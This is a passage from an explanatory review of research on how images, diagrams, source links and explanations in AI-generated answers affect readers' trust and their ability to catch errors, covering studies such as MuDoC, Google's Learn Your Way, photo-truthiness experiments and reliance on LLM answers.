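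In their 2025 paper, they used the same theory to explain why MuDoC had not helped, suggesting that the extra information and unfamiliar features may have overloaded students' working memory. Both explanations could be right, since the earlier study had harder tasks and more time pressure. But comments from the 2026 trial don't clearly support the newer explanation, because seven MuDoC users complained of cognitive overload, compared with five TexDoC users and four DocSearch users.

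A simpler explanation is that MuDoC's figures probably gave its users an advantage on visual questions, whether or not they understood meiosis better. Seven of the ten questions on the second test were visual, compared with three on the first. The average conversation with MuDoC included three different figures, some of which appeared more than once.

The visual questions were a fair test of learning, since biology students need to understand diagrams of meiosis. But these questions make it hard to tell whether the figures improved understanding in general. Separate scores for the visual and non-visual questions would help, although three non-visual questions are too few for a reliable result.

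Neither MuDoC study planted errors in the chatbots' answers, so neither measured error detection. The newer versions of MuDoC and TexDoC would be well suited to an experiment with planted errors, because they differ in little besides the pictures.

### Google's Learn Your Way

Google has tested a more elaborate system, Learn Your Way, which uses AI to turn a textbook chapter into illustrated text with quizzes, slides, a narrated video, an audio lesson and a mind map. In *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (2025), Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues randomly assigned 60 high school students to study a chapter on the adolescent brain with either Learn Your Way or an ordinary PDF reader.

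Students who used Learn Your Way averaged 9.2 out of 12 on an immediate test, compared with 8.2 for the PDF group. On a short test three to seven days later, they averaged 4.7 out of 6, compared with 4.0. The researchers reported p-values of .029 and .03 from one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give about .06 for both, just above the usual .05 threshold.

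Even if the benefit is real, it may have little to do with pictures, because every student in the Learn Your Way group used quizzes with feedback and the PDF group had none. Heldreth and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the gain. Google also funded the study and took part in its design and analysis.

*GenAIReading* (2025), which used simpler additions to textbook reading, reports that test scores rose by 4.58% with AI-generated images and by 1.25% with AI-written summaries. Like the Learn Your Way trial, it tested what people learned from the material, not whether they could find mistakes in it.

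### Real figures with false descriptions

MuDoC takes its figures from the textbook, while Learn Your Way generates illustrations. One participant in the 2025 MuDoC study pointed out that the chatbot's images could not be hallucinated because they were clipped from the document. Taneja and colleagues make the same point in explaining why students trusted MuDoC.

The participant was right about the images themselves. A figure of meiosis clipped from the textbook shows what the illustrator drew, and a reader can click on it to see the original. But the figure may still be irrelevant, or the chatbot may describe it incorrectly.

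In early tests of MuDoC, Taneja and Goel found that some figures were only loosely related to the topic. In one case, the model also made up part of its description of an image. The researchers found that this happened more often when the model received several images at once, and they thought that retrieving fewer might help.

MuDoC also writes new captions for the figures it clips, so it could put a real textbook diagram of the first division of meiosis above a caption saying that the copies of each chromosome are separating. A careful reader could see that the caption was wrong, but someone who assumed that it came from the textbook too might not check, and the real figure would make the error more believable to them.

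Despite these risks, clipped figures can help readers catch errors. The illustrator drew the figure without seeing the chatbot's answer, so the figure can contradict a mistake in that answer. If an AI system instead draws a diagram from its own false sentence, the diagram may show the copies separating too, and a reader who compared it with the text would find no mismatch.

### Errors in AI-generated diagrams

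Image generators used to make many obvious mistakes. The review *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* describes how Temsah and colleagues evaluated 110 images of normal and diseased hearts from DALL-E 3, an image model that OpenAI released in 2023. They found that 80.8% were anatomically incorrect or fabricated and 85.2% contained incorrect text.

Having a language model write code to draw a diagram avoids most spelling errors. In *CAGE*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) gave several older AI models 400 requests for school diagrams. GPT-4o's image generator got 73.8% of the requested labels exactly right, compared with 97.2% when GPT-4o wrote drawing code. But people with experience in educational design or publishing rated the generated images 4.2 out of 5 for visual appeal and the code-drawn ones 2.1. If readers take a professional appearance as a sign of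 accuracy, they will tend to trust the diagrams with more label errors.

An arrow that points the wrong way in an illustration can look normal, so readers may miss it more easily than a misspelled label. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025) reports that even the most advanced image models struggled with educational illustrations. Google's LearnLM Team, which developed Learn Your Way, trained a model specially for the task, but education experts still rated its illustrations lowest of all the system's components.

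Newer models do better but still make mistakes. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tests image models on 1,300 illustrations from natural-science papers. Each model has to recreate an illustration from a written description, and another AI model scores the result. GPT Image 2 earned 81% of the available points for showing the right objects, but only 57% for the relations between them, such as which object acts on which.

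Those scores include omissions, so they are not error rates. About 14% of the relations that GPT Image 2 drew had no basis in either the description or the original figure, which is closer to an error rate, though some of these additions may be true. In a diagram of the heart, even one unsupported arrow from the small muscles to the valves could make the false sentence about the muscles pulling the valves open look correct.

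AI judges can miss such errors too. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) compares the scores that two AI models gave to the same set of generated diagrams, many of which had small faults such as arrows that led nowhere. GPT-6 Astra penalized these faults heavily and gave the diagrams an overall score of 18.3, the lowest of any method in the comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooked them and gave the diagrams 56.5, the highest.

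Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SciDiagBench*, note that an AI judge may score a neat but incorrect diagram too highly, because layout is easier to see than logical and factual errors. They therefore have the judge score appearance and accuracy separately. They also asked three doctoral students to compare AI-generated diagrams with the human-made originals. In the 105 pairs on which the students broadly agreed, they preferred the generated diagram 35 times. That is impressive for the image generators, but it doesn't show that the diagrams the students preferred were accurate.

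An experiment with eye diagrams came closer to testing whether people notice such errors. *Learning ophthalmic anatomy with AI-generated visual resource* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied 121 university students in Shanghai. After a lecture on the eye, 66 of them searched three AI-generated diagrams for planted errors, such as a misplaced macula (the area of sharpest vision). The others labelled ordinary diagrams.

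The two exercises produced no significant difference in knowledge. Students without medical training were more satisfied with the error-finding exercise (9.2 versus 7.5 out of 10), while medical students liked both about equally. Luo and colleagues measured knowledge, satisfaction and workload, but not the share of planted errors that students found. The students also knew that each altered diagram contained an error, and they had a correct version to compare it with, so even a high detection rate would have been hard to apply to everyday use of AI.

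## Photographs that make claims seem true

A picture can mislead people even if it contains no mistakes. For example, people are slightly more likely to believe the false claim that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches if a photograph of macadamia nuts appears beside it. The photograph is a *nonprobative picture*, which means it is related to the claim but gives no evidence for or against it. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) named the effect "truthiness" in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, after the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth that comes from the gut.

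### The same photo for "alive" and "dead"

In the first experiment, 92 psychology students in New Zealand saw the names of 80 celebrities, one at a time, and had three seconds to respond to each. Half of the students judged the claim "This famous person is alive", and the other half judged "This famous person is dead". Half of the celebrities were alive. Half of the names came with a photo of the celebrity at work, such as one of John Key, then New Zealand's prime minister, at a podium with microphones and a flag.

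Photos made students more inclined to answer "true" whether they were judging "alive" or "dead". The photo of Key shows that he was alive when someone took it, so if students had used it as evidence of that, those judging "dead" would have answered "true" less often. Since the two claims can't both have become more likely, the photos must have made people readier to accept whichever claim they were judging.

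An experiment with 48 students in Canada had the same result. For unfamiliar names, the reported statistics imply that response bias shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in New Zealand and 0.5 in Canada. For familiar names, neither experiment found a statistically significant shift.

Newman and colleagues also tested whether photos have this effect just because people trust photographs, which are often good evidence that something happened. They gave half of another 54 students photos with some of the names and the other half short descriptions instead. Key's description would have read something like "white male, short brown straight hair, political leader, podium". The descriptions increased "true" answers about as much as the photos did, although a study this small could miss a moderate difference. A few irrelevant written details in an AI answer might therefore have the same effect.

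In the last experiment, 70 students judged trivia claims, half of which came with a photo of the claim's subject. Photos again increased "true" answers. The increase was clear for hard claims, which people get right about half the time, but not significant for easy ones. These students leaned toward "true" even without photos, so the photos were not just correcting a reluctance to agree.

The photos changed response bias, but that doesn't tell us whether they also changed sensitivity. *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) reports eight later experiments in which photos had no consistent effect on sensitivity. Photos therefore seem to make people accept more claims, both true and false, without making them clearly better or worse at telling the two apart. This is roughly the opposite of what the stern warning did to Ben,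 the checker who became suspicious of every answer.

### Ease or apparent evidence

The leading explanation is that a photo makes a claim easier to process. Someone who has never heard of John Key sees the flag and microphones in his photo, guesses that he is a politician, and can now imagine him doing things. The claim about him then feels easier to grasp, and the person mistakes this ease, which psychologists call *fluency*, for a sign of truth.

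People misread fluency in other situations too. In an older memory experiment, participants were more likely to think they had already studied the word "boat" when they read it in "The stormy seas tossed the boat" than in "He saved up his money and bought a boat". The first sentence makes the word easy to anticipate, and participants mistook that ease for familiarity.

The rival explanation is that people treat the photo as evidence, even though it isn't. When Newman and colleagues asked a few students to think aloud, one accepted the claim about macadamia nuts "because they kind of look like peaches". People may also assume that nobody would show them a photo unless it supported the claim.

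The two explanations usually make the same predictions, but Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in *When photos backfire*, found a case where they differ. In two experiments, they asked 1,200 people to judge comparisons about three months in the future, such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than roses". Earlier research suggests that people think about the shrimp first and then compare them with the roses. If the fluency explanation is right, a photo of shrimp should make this easier and raise belief, while a photo of roses should make it harder and lower belief. But if people treat any related photo as evidence, both photos should raise belief.

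Half of the people judged claims about familiar commodities, like shrimp and roses, and half judged claims about obscure ones, like betel and leghorn. The table shows how often they answered "true".

| Photo | Obscure, experiment 1 | Obscure, experiment 2 | Familiar, experiment 1 | Familiar, experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First commodity | 61.5% | 58.0% | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| None | 52.6% | 51.0% | 53.6% | 52.3% |
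| Second commodity | 49.7% | 52.1% | 45.8% | 47.0% |

A photo of the first commodity raised acceptance by 7 to 9 percentage points when the commodities were obscure, but made almost no difference when they were familiar and already easy to imagine. A photo of the second commodity lowered acceptance by 5 to 8 points, but only when the commodities were familiar.

This is fairly strong evidence for the fluency account. A photo might also make a commodity seem more important, so people expect its price to rise. That would explain why a photo of roses lowers belief in the claim about shrimp, but not why this happens only with familiar commodities. Some people may also use photos as evidence, as the student who compared the nuts with peaches did.

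The effect of photos may also differ for predictions. In experiments by Newman, Azad and colleagues (2016), photos made positive predictions more believable but hardly changed belief in negative ones.

### Why some claims need to lack photos

In the 2015 experiments, the effect depended on what else people saw. In the first three, with about 200 people each, a third of the hard trivia claims came with a related photo, a third with an unrelated one (such as a trash can beside the claim about macadamia nuts), and a third with none. People answered "true" more often when claims had related photos, while unrelated photos made no difference. A fourth experiment used only false claims, and students still rated them more likely to be true when they came with related photos (5.25 versus 5.06 on a nine-point scale).

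In the next two experiments, the photos each person saw were either all related to the claims or all unrelated. This time, the unrelated photos made people slightly less likely to answer "true". Newman and colleagues suggest that people who see a mixture look for a connection between each photo and its claim, and so find the unrelated photos less jarring.

In the last two experiments, each person saw related photos with every claim, unrelated photos with every claim, or no photos, and the effect disappeared. The estimated shift in response bias from related photos was −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.07), compared with 0.16 (0.09 to 0.23) in the first three experiments. A positive number means more "true" answers. Comparing different groups of people is less sensitive, but the interval is narrow enough to make a shift of the usual size unlikely.

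The fluency account can explain this if people don't notice that a claim is easy to process unless other claims are harder. Alternatively, people may look for clues that vary from one claim to the next, so a photo that appears with every claim doesn't seem like a clue.

### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

*The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) describes an experiment in which people judged trivia claims, half of them with photos, and returned 48 hours later to judge the same claims without photos. The photos from the first session still made claims seem more true, by about as much as before. But some people may have remembered their first answers and repeated them.

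King-Nyberg's master's thesis at the University of Victoria in Canada, *The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (2025), avoids that problem, though over a much shorter delay. It reports six preregistered experiments with about 1,750 people. In five of them, some claims came with photos. One group judged whether the claims were true with the photos in view. Another group first read the claims without judging them, then did another task, and then judged the claims with no photos in view.

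Photos raised the estimated share of "true" answers from 54% to 58% in the first group and from 75% to 80% in the second. So a photo can influence a judgment people make after they stop seeing it, even if they have no earlier answer to repeat. In the remaining experiment, the second group saw only the photos before judging the claims, and the photos had no detectable effect.

Seeing a claim twice also had a far larger effect than seeing a photo with it. Repeating a claim without a photo raised "true" answers by about 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for adding a photo to a new claim. An AI answer that states an error in its opening paragraph and again in its summary may gain more credibility from the repetition than from any picture.

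The average effect of photos that people saw while judging was a Cohen's d of 0.21 in the five experiments, close to what most published studies report. This average excludes the one experiment in which photos had no significant effect on either group. Including it would lower the average to about 0.19, which is still a small but real effect.

Suppose pictures had an effect of this size on someone checking AI answers, making them four percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If they checked 100 answers and 30 were wrong, they would miss about one more error and wrongly reject about three fewer correct answers. They would make slightly more right decisions overall, because most of the answers are correct. The pictures would do more harm than good only if missing an error is much worse than rejecting a correct answer, as it often is.

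The effect also varied between claims. For 12 of the 56 claims, people answered "true" less often with a photo in view than with no photo. One was the false claim "The mouth of a sea urchin is on its top". People may have looked for the mouth in the photo and not found it, in which case the photo gave them some evidence after all. But a photo also lowered belief in the true claim that Alberto Fujimori was president of Peru, perhaps because he had Japanese parents and didn't look the way people expected.

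Taking more time to answer may weaken a photo's effect. King-Nyberg estimates that a photo raised the share of "true" answers from 67% to 73% when people answered within about two seconds, but only from 54% to 56% at ten seconds. However, people chose how long to take, so the slower answers may have differed in other ways, and claims that took longer with a photo did not show smaller effects. An experiment that assigned people to answer quickly or slowly would be more convincing.

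Pulm, Gast and Rummel (2024), in *A picture corrects a thousand words*, tested 98 people and found no bias from photos, either immediately or after 48 hours. This is only weak evidence against the effect. King-Nyberg calculated that a reliable test with the photos in view needs about 250 people. If the two designs are about equally sensitive, a study with 98 people would miss the effect about half the time.

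Pulm and colleagues also told people, after some of their judgments, whether the claim was true. This feedback helped people tell true claims from false ones, especially when it came with a photo, but it also made them more inclined to answer "true". The result suggests that a picture can help people learn from a correction. However, the researchers giving the feedback already knew the right answers, and this help is useful only after someone has found the error.

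### Decorative, explanatory and evidential pictures

The review *Misinformed by images* (Newman and Schwarz, 2024) classifies images by how they relate to the claims beside them. A useful division for AI answers is between decorative, explanatory and evidential pictures.

A decorative picture, such as a photo of a smiling cardiologist in an answer about heart valves, fits the topic but neither explains nor supports the text's claims. The photos in the truthiness experiments were mostly decorative, so the findings apply most directly to pictures of this kind. Mayer's coherence principle is to leave such pictures out because they can distract learners, and the truthiness experiments suggest they may also make false sentences more believable.

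An explanatory picture, like the cutaway diagram of the heart, shows how something is built or how it works. *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (2013), an article in The Jury Expert about photographs in court, says pictures aid understanding most when an idea is difficult, and people are most susceptible to truthiness when a claim is unfamiliar. The beginner who learns most from the heart diagram may therefore also be the reader most likely to believe the false claim that small muscles pull the valves open. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used photos of people and things, not diagrams. But Newman and Schwarz do conclude that images that match a text can help people understand false claims as well as true ones.

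An evidential picture gives evidence about whether a claim is true. For example, a chart of recordings from a beating heart could show that the small muscles attached to the valves tense while the valves are shut, which is hard to reconcile with the false claim that the muscles pull the valves open. A reader who understands the chart has a reason to reject that claim and no new reason to reject the true ones, so the chart could raise sensitivity, the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

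A picture can be evidence for one sentence and not for another, as with the heart diagram. If an AI system puts one picture beside a paragraph with five claims, the picture may be evidence for only one of them but make the other four seem true as well.

A fake picture can also look like evidence. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 people in the United States 20 false headlines with AI-generated images and 20 true headlines with real photos. People rated how realistic each image was and how much evidence it gave for the headline, then rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10. For false headlines, each extra point of rated realism was associated with about 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point of rated evidence with about 0.29 points more.

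These are correlations, and part of the link with evidence may arise because people who already find a headline plausible see its image as stronger evidence. Every headline in the experiment also had an image, so the results can't show how much the images added.

Guo and colleagues had 150 other people judge the same headlines without first rating the images. This group believed the false headlines more than the people who had rated the images (4.41 versus 4.14), but belief in the true ones was almost the same (4.78 versus 4.81). So examining the images may have helped people tell true from false, which is what a checker needs, and not just made them suspicious. The difference is small and comes from comparing two separate experiments.

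### What to expect from pictures in AI answers

There seems to be no published experiment that adds pictures to chatbot answers with planted errors and measures how many of the errors people catch. One of the closest, *Do Images Clarify?* (Siro, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025), studied the questions that a search system asks to find out what someone wants, such as "What style of wedding dress are you looking for?" The 73 participants strongly preferred answering questions that came with images, but they wrote fuller replies without them, which led to better search results. When they had to rewrite the original search query, images helped them write more precise ones. Participants' preferences were therefore a poor guide to their performance, but they did not have to judge whether anything was true.

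For now, predictions about AI answers have to come from trivia experiments, in which people judged single sentences, often quickly and mostly by guessing. Someone reading an AI answer can take longer and open a source, which should weaken the effect of a photograph. But Newman and Schwarz argue that laboratory experiments may underestimate the influence of images, because participants have to read every claim. Outside the laboratory, a picture may attract readers to a false paragraph they would otherwise have skipped.

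Most interleaved answers illustrate only some paragraphs, and truthiness seems to require that contrast. If only the paragraph on valves has a picture, the false sentence in it may seem slightly more credible than the rest of the answer. If every paragraph has a picture, the effect may disappear. A rater who compares an illustrated answer with a plain one also sees the contrast, and might favour the illustrated answer for the wrong reason. Readers can't rely on a badly chosen picture to make them suspicious, since unrelated photos had no effect in the 2015 experiments when they were mixed with related ones.

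Researchers who give illustrated AI answers to one group and plain answers to another may find no difference in how many errors people accept, even though pictures make people believe the illustrated paragraphs of an answer more than the others. It would be better to plant errors in several paragraphs of the same answer, illustrate only some of those paragraphs, and vary which ones have pictures from reader to reader.

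## Pictures and the feeling of having understood

The truthiness experiments measured belief in single claims. A picture can also affect how well readers think they have understood a whole explanation, and readers who feel they have understood have less reason to open a source link. This feeling is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, because people can understand a false explanation, such as the AI's account of how the small muscles pull the heart's valves open. People also often misjudge how well they have understood a text, even when the text is accurate.

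### Predicting your own test score

To study these misjudgments, researchers have people read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test about each one, and then take the tests. *Metacognitive effects of instructional visuals* explains two ways to score the predictions. *Absolute accuracy* depends on the average gap between a person's predicted and actual scores. *Relative accuracy* is the correlation between the two across the texts.

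Suppose a student predicts she will score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% on tests about the heart, lungs, kidneys and nerves, then scores 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%. Her predictions are 20 points too high, but her relative accuracy is perfect (a correlation of 1 between predictions and scores) because she knows which topics she understands best. Another student predicts 50%, 50%, 60% and 60% and gets the same scores as her. He is off by only 15 points on average, but his correlation is −0.89, and he would reread the wrong chapters. Relative accuracy probably matters more for checking, since a reader with limited time has to know which paragraphs to go back to.

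In two studies, pictures didn't help readers judge their own understanding more accurately. *Metacognitive effects of instructional visuals* summarizes an experiment by Serra and Dunlosky (2010) in which students read a text about lightning with explanatory diagrams, decorative photographs or no pictures. The diagrams improved test scores. The photographs didn't, but they still raised students' opinions of how much they had learned. Relative accuracy was about the same in all three groups. *Do illustrations help or harm metacomprehension accuracy?* (Jaeger and Wiley, 2014) also found that explanatory pictures made no difference to relative accuracy, while decorative ones made it worse.

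One explanation is that students believe pictures help them learn, so they assume they have learned more when they have seen some. Another is that pictures make a text feel easier, and readers mistake that ease for understanding, much as they can mistake it for truth.

*Metacognitive effects of instructional visuals* also reports new experiments with diagrams that repeated part of the text's content. In one, 115 students read four chemistry texts. Those who had diagrams expected to do better on a multiple-choice test than those who didn't (d = 0.39), but the two groups scored almost the same (d = 0.01). The students with diagrams were also worse at predicting which texts they would do well on.

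In an experiment with 163 students and biology texts, by contrast, diagrams had no significant effect on the accuracy of students' test predictions, but they made students' judgments of how well they could draw each process less accurate (d = 0.51). This is a less convincing sign of harm, because the researchers compared the drawing judgments with scores on a multiple-choice test, and someone who has just seen a diagram may be right to think they could draw it. When the chemistry students had to draw, the diagrams had no significant effect on the relative accuracy of their drawing judgments but worsened the absolute accuracy.

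The evidence that explanatory diagrams make people worse at judging their own understanding is only moderate. But in the three experiments that compared these judgments with test scores, the diagrams didn't significantly improve any measure of the judgments' accuracy. The researchers always put the diagrams at the bottom of the page, and they might have worked better next to the relevant sentences.

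The chemistry students' explanations of how they had judged their ability to draw suggest what goes wrong. Among those who mentioned visual information, 19 of the 24 who had read text alone said they had relied on how well they could picture the process. Of the 35 who had seen diagrams, 30 said they had relied on remembering a picture. Remembering that a diagram showed two molecules colliding is much easier than working out why the collision causes a reaction.

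Knowing the subject may not solve the problem. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (1987), Glenberg and Epstein had students with varying amounts of coursework in physics or music theory read texts on both. The more expertise students had in a field, the less their confidence about individual texts in that field matched their test results. They seem to have based their confidence on whether they saw themselves as knowledgeable in the field, rather than on how well they had understood each text. The finding may not apply to professionals, since the participants were students.

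### Contradictions that readers miss

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, came closer to testing error detection. They showed 94 students examples of contradictions in a practice text, then gave each student three short texts and told them to look for contradictions. In two of the three texts, the last sentence contradicted the one before it. In a text about politics, for example, one sentence described frequent changes in voters' preferences, and the next explained "this stability".

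To get credit, students had to write down the numbers of the two contradictory sentences and explain the conflict, so being suspicious of everything wouldn't have helped. They also rated how well they had understood each text on a four-point scale. Glenberg and colleagues counted an "illusion of knowing" when a student missed the contradiction but rated their understanding 3 or 4.

| Length of text | Wording of the contradiction | Missed it | Missed it and felt they had understood |
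| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One paragraph | Refers back ("this stability") | 5 of 47 (11%) | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| One paragraph | Sounds new ("thus stabilizing") | 15 of 47 (32%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs | Refers back | 17 of 47 (36%) | 11 of 47 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs | Sounds new | 29 of 47 (62%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |

The wording mattered because a phrase like "this stability" makes readers look back to see which stability it means, and they notice the conflict. But "thus stabilizing political opinions" sounds like a new conclusion, so readers add it to what they have read without comparing the two. The two extra paragraphs probably made contradictions harder to catch by giving readers more ideas to connect the last sentence to. Both results suggest that contradictions in AI answers are hard to catch, since these answers are often long and full of confident conclusions.

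The students' ratings of their own understanding were also a poor sign of whether they had missed a contradiction. They rated their understanding 3 or 4 in 80% of cases when they caught the contradiction and in 68% of cases when they missed it.

These students knew there might be something to find. In an earlier, unpublished study, Glenberg and colleagues had asked people to read a 1,600-word text carefully, without telling them to look for contradictions. A passage near the end conflicted with something the earlier text implied. Although 95% of the readers were confident they had understood the passage, none noticed the conflict.

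The false sentence about the heart valves may be even harder to catch, because nothing else in the answer contradicts it. A picture might expose the error if it shows something that the sentence rules out. Schüler (2017), in *Investigating gaze behavior during processing of inconsistent text-picture information*, tested whether people notice such conflicts. In two experiments, with 51 and 45 people, some participants studied material in which the text and picture disagreed on one or two pages. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the material differently from people whose text and pictures always agreed, which suggests that they had trouble fitting the two together. But in the second experiment, most of them didn't remember the inconsistency when Schüler asked afterwards.

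*Investigating text‐picture integration in videos with the multimedia contradiction paradigm* (Schüler and Merkt, 2021) found the same thing with videos in which the narration and the picture disagreed at one point. The conflict changed where people looked, but only a few remembered it later. People's memories also shifted towards what the picture had shown.

Some people may have noticed the conflict and then forgotten it, since the questions came after they had finished learning. Asking readers to mark errors as they go would test detection better. Still, people's eyes can evidently react to a mismatch even when they draw no lasting conclusion from it.

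When an AI answer puts a correct textbook figure beside a false sentence, the shift towards the picture could leave a learner with the right idea, but it could also lead a rater to approve the answer without realizing that the text is wrong. If the error is instead in a figure the AI drew, the shift hurts the learner too.

### Using a picture as a second account

A picture is most useful for checking when it covers the same point as the text and the reader compares the two. Schüler's results suggest that people start this comparison without being told to, but often don't finish it.

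Asking readers to explain what they see may help. Jaeger and Wiley found that explanatory pictures did make students' judgments of their own understanding more accurate when the students were told to explain the text to themselves as they read. In *Scaffolding self-regulated learning from causal-relations texts*, students completed diagrams of the causes and effects in a text, and this also made their judgments more accurate. Readers who have to fill in a diagram find out which parts they can't complete, gaps they may never discover by looking at a finished one.

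A reader of the heart answer could try this with the valves. To explain how the small muscles open them, the reader has to say when the muscles tighten. The diagram shows that the muscles are part of the wall of the heart's lower chambers, so they presumably tighten when those chambers squeeze. But the valves between the upper and lower chambers need to be shut then, or blood would flow backwards. Together, the diagram and this reasoning give the reader a good reason to open the textbook, though the diagram alone doesn't refute the false claim that the muscles open the valves.

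The order in which people see the text and the picture may also matter. Wang, Sun and Szafir (2026), in *Multimodal Data Comprehension*, showed charts and passages from New York Times articles to 60 people online and 8 in person. When people saw the chart first, they described various patterns, suggested possible causes, and then used the text to refine their ideas. When they read the text first, they mostly used the chart to confirm it.

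The experiment included no planted errors, so it can't show that seeing the chart first helps people catch them. But looking for confirmation is a bad way to find mistakes, and readers may do this when an AI answer puts each picture below the paragraph it illustrates. Putting the picture first would be an easy change to test.

### Diagrams of AI reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, often at such length that few people would read it all. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes ReTrace, a tool that turns this text into an interactive diagram. A second AI model sorts the steps into phases, such as defining the problem or checking the first solution, and summarizes each phase. One version of the diagram shows the phases as coloured blocks, and the other shows them on a timeline. In both, users can click on a phase to see the original text.

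Eighteen people each used both diagrams and the plain text, with a different problem each time. Researchers scored each person's summaries of the model's strategy from 0 to 2, without knowing which format the person had used. The median score was 1.5 with either diagram and 1.0 with the text. People also found the work less demanding with the diagrams, though the difference in overall workload was statistically significant only for the blocks.

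Other measures were less favourable. When people had to find the step at which the model became confident in its answer, 13 of 18 succeeded with the blocks, 11 with the plain text and only 8 with the timeline. But 17 of the 18 preferred a diagram to the plain text, including 6 who chose the timeline. People also estimated how much of the reasoning was checking much more accurately with the diagrams, but this hardly tested understanding, because the diagrams displayed the percentage.

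Felder and colleagues argue that diagrams like these can help people trust a model to the right degree. Most participants said that understanding the reasoning better made them trust the model more, though some became more doubtful after seeing how often it hesitated and rechecked its work. Confidence ratings were similar in all three formats.

The study doesn't show whether this trust was justified. When people judged whether the model's answers were correct, 17 of 18 were right with the plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were so easy that people could solve them without help. One asked how many clips someone sold in total after selling 48 in April and half as many in May. The diagrams could therefore hardly improve on the plain text. Felder and colleagues also planted no errors in the reasoning, so they couldn't measure whether the diagrams helped people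 find a wrong step.

### AI explanations of diagrams

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) did the reverse, adding AI-written text to existing pictures. They used seven visualizations of what influenced an AI model's predictions. One was a heat map of a circuit board, with yellow marking the area that made the model suspect a defect. The 128 participants saw every visualization both on its own and with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, they rated on five-point scales how much they agreed with "I understand how the model works" and how much they trusted the prediction.

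The explanations raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. People whose sense of understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust. In a statistical model, perceived understanding accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust. That fits the idea that people trust an AI system more because they feel they understand it. But a good impression of the explanation could have raised both ratings, and Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish the cause.

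Some of the trust may also have come from promotional claims in the explanations. The researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and its explanation of the circuit board included the claim that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reason to trust the system even for someone who doesn't understand the heat map. The circuit board also produced the largest rise in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points.

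It's unclear how carefully people read the explanations. They had much more text to read but spent only about 5% longer on each page, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the explanations or looked less closely at the pictures.

Truss and colleagues consider two interpretations of their results. The explanations may have helped people understand the visualizations, or they may have sounded logical enough to create an illusion of understanding. Ratings are not enough to tell which is right. In the 2026 MuDoC trial, for instance, people rated the text-only chatbot about as highly as the one with figures, even though they scored lower on the test after using it. Truss and colleagues did not test whether people could spot a wrong prediction or a false explanation, and they recommend error-detection tasks for evaluating such explanations when the stakes are high.

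## Clickable sources and the acceptance of wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how source links affect whether people accept wrong answers. They began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and the number doubled on each square after that. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. A participant believed its answer at first, but noticed the mistake after checking sources. Participants answered correctly 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

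### An experiment with right and wrong answers

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight questions that each had two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (it's about half). For each question they saw an answer from "Theta", supposedly a new AI system. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

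Four of the eight answers were wrong, though participants didn't know how many. One wrong answer stood alone, one came with a paragraph of explanation, one with three source links, and one with both. The correct answers varied in the same way. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the internet.

The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's. The last two columns apply the signal detection formulas to these averages, counting disagreement with a wrong answer as a caught error.

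| Presentation | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed with correct answers | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer alone | 78.2% | 67.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| With explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| With sources | 68.2% | 73.4% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| With both | 76.9% | 79.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

When there was no explanation, sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept correct ones, a statistically significant difference in effect (p = .002). This was an improvement in sensitivity, like Carla's when she read the passages, but much smaller. Explanations made people more likely to accept both kinds of answer, so they mainly affected response bias.

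A negative sensitivity means that people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. This happened because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They took surprising facts from children's books and kept only the questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right. The wrong answer therefore often sounded more plausible than the correct one. Many people would have chosen it without Theta's help, so the 78.2% overstates Theta's influence.

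The choice of questions also means that the improvement started from a very low level. Half of the AI's answers in this experiment were wrong, so someone who flipped a coin for every question would get about 50% right. People got 44.5% right when they saw the answer alone and 52.6% when it came with sources.

### Why an explanation weakened the benefit

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points when there was no explanation, but by only 6 when there was one. This difference could be due to chance, since Kim and colleagues found no significant three-way interaction between sources, explanations and the correctness of the answer. But there are good reasons to expect a difference like this.

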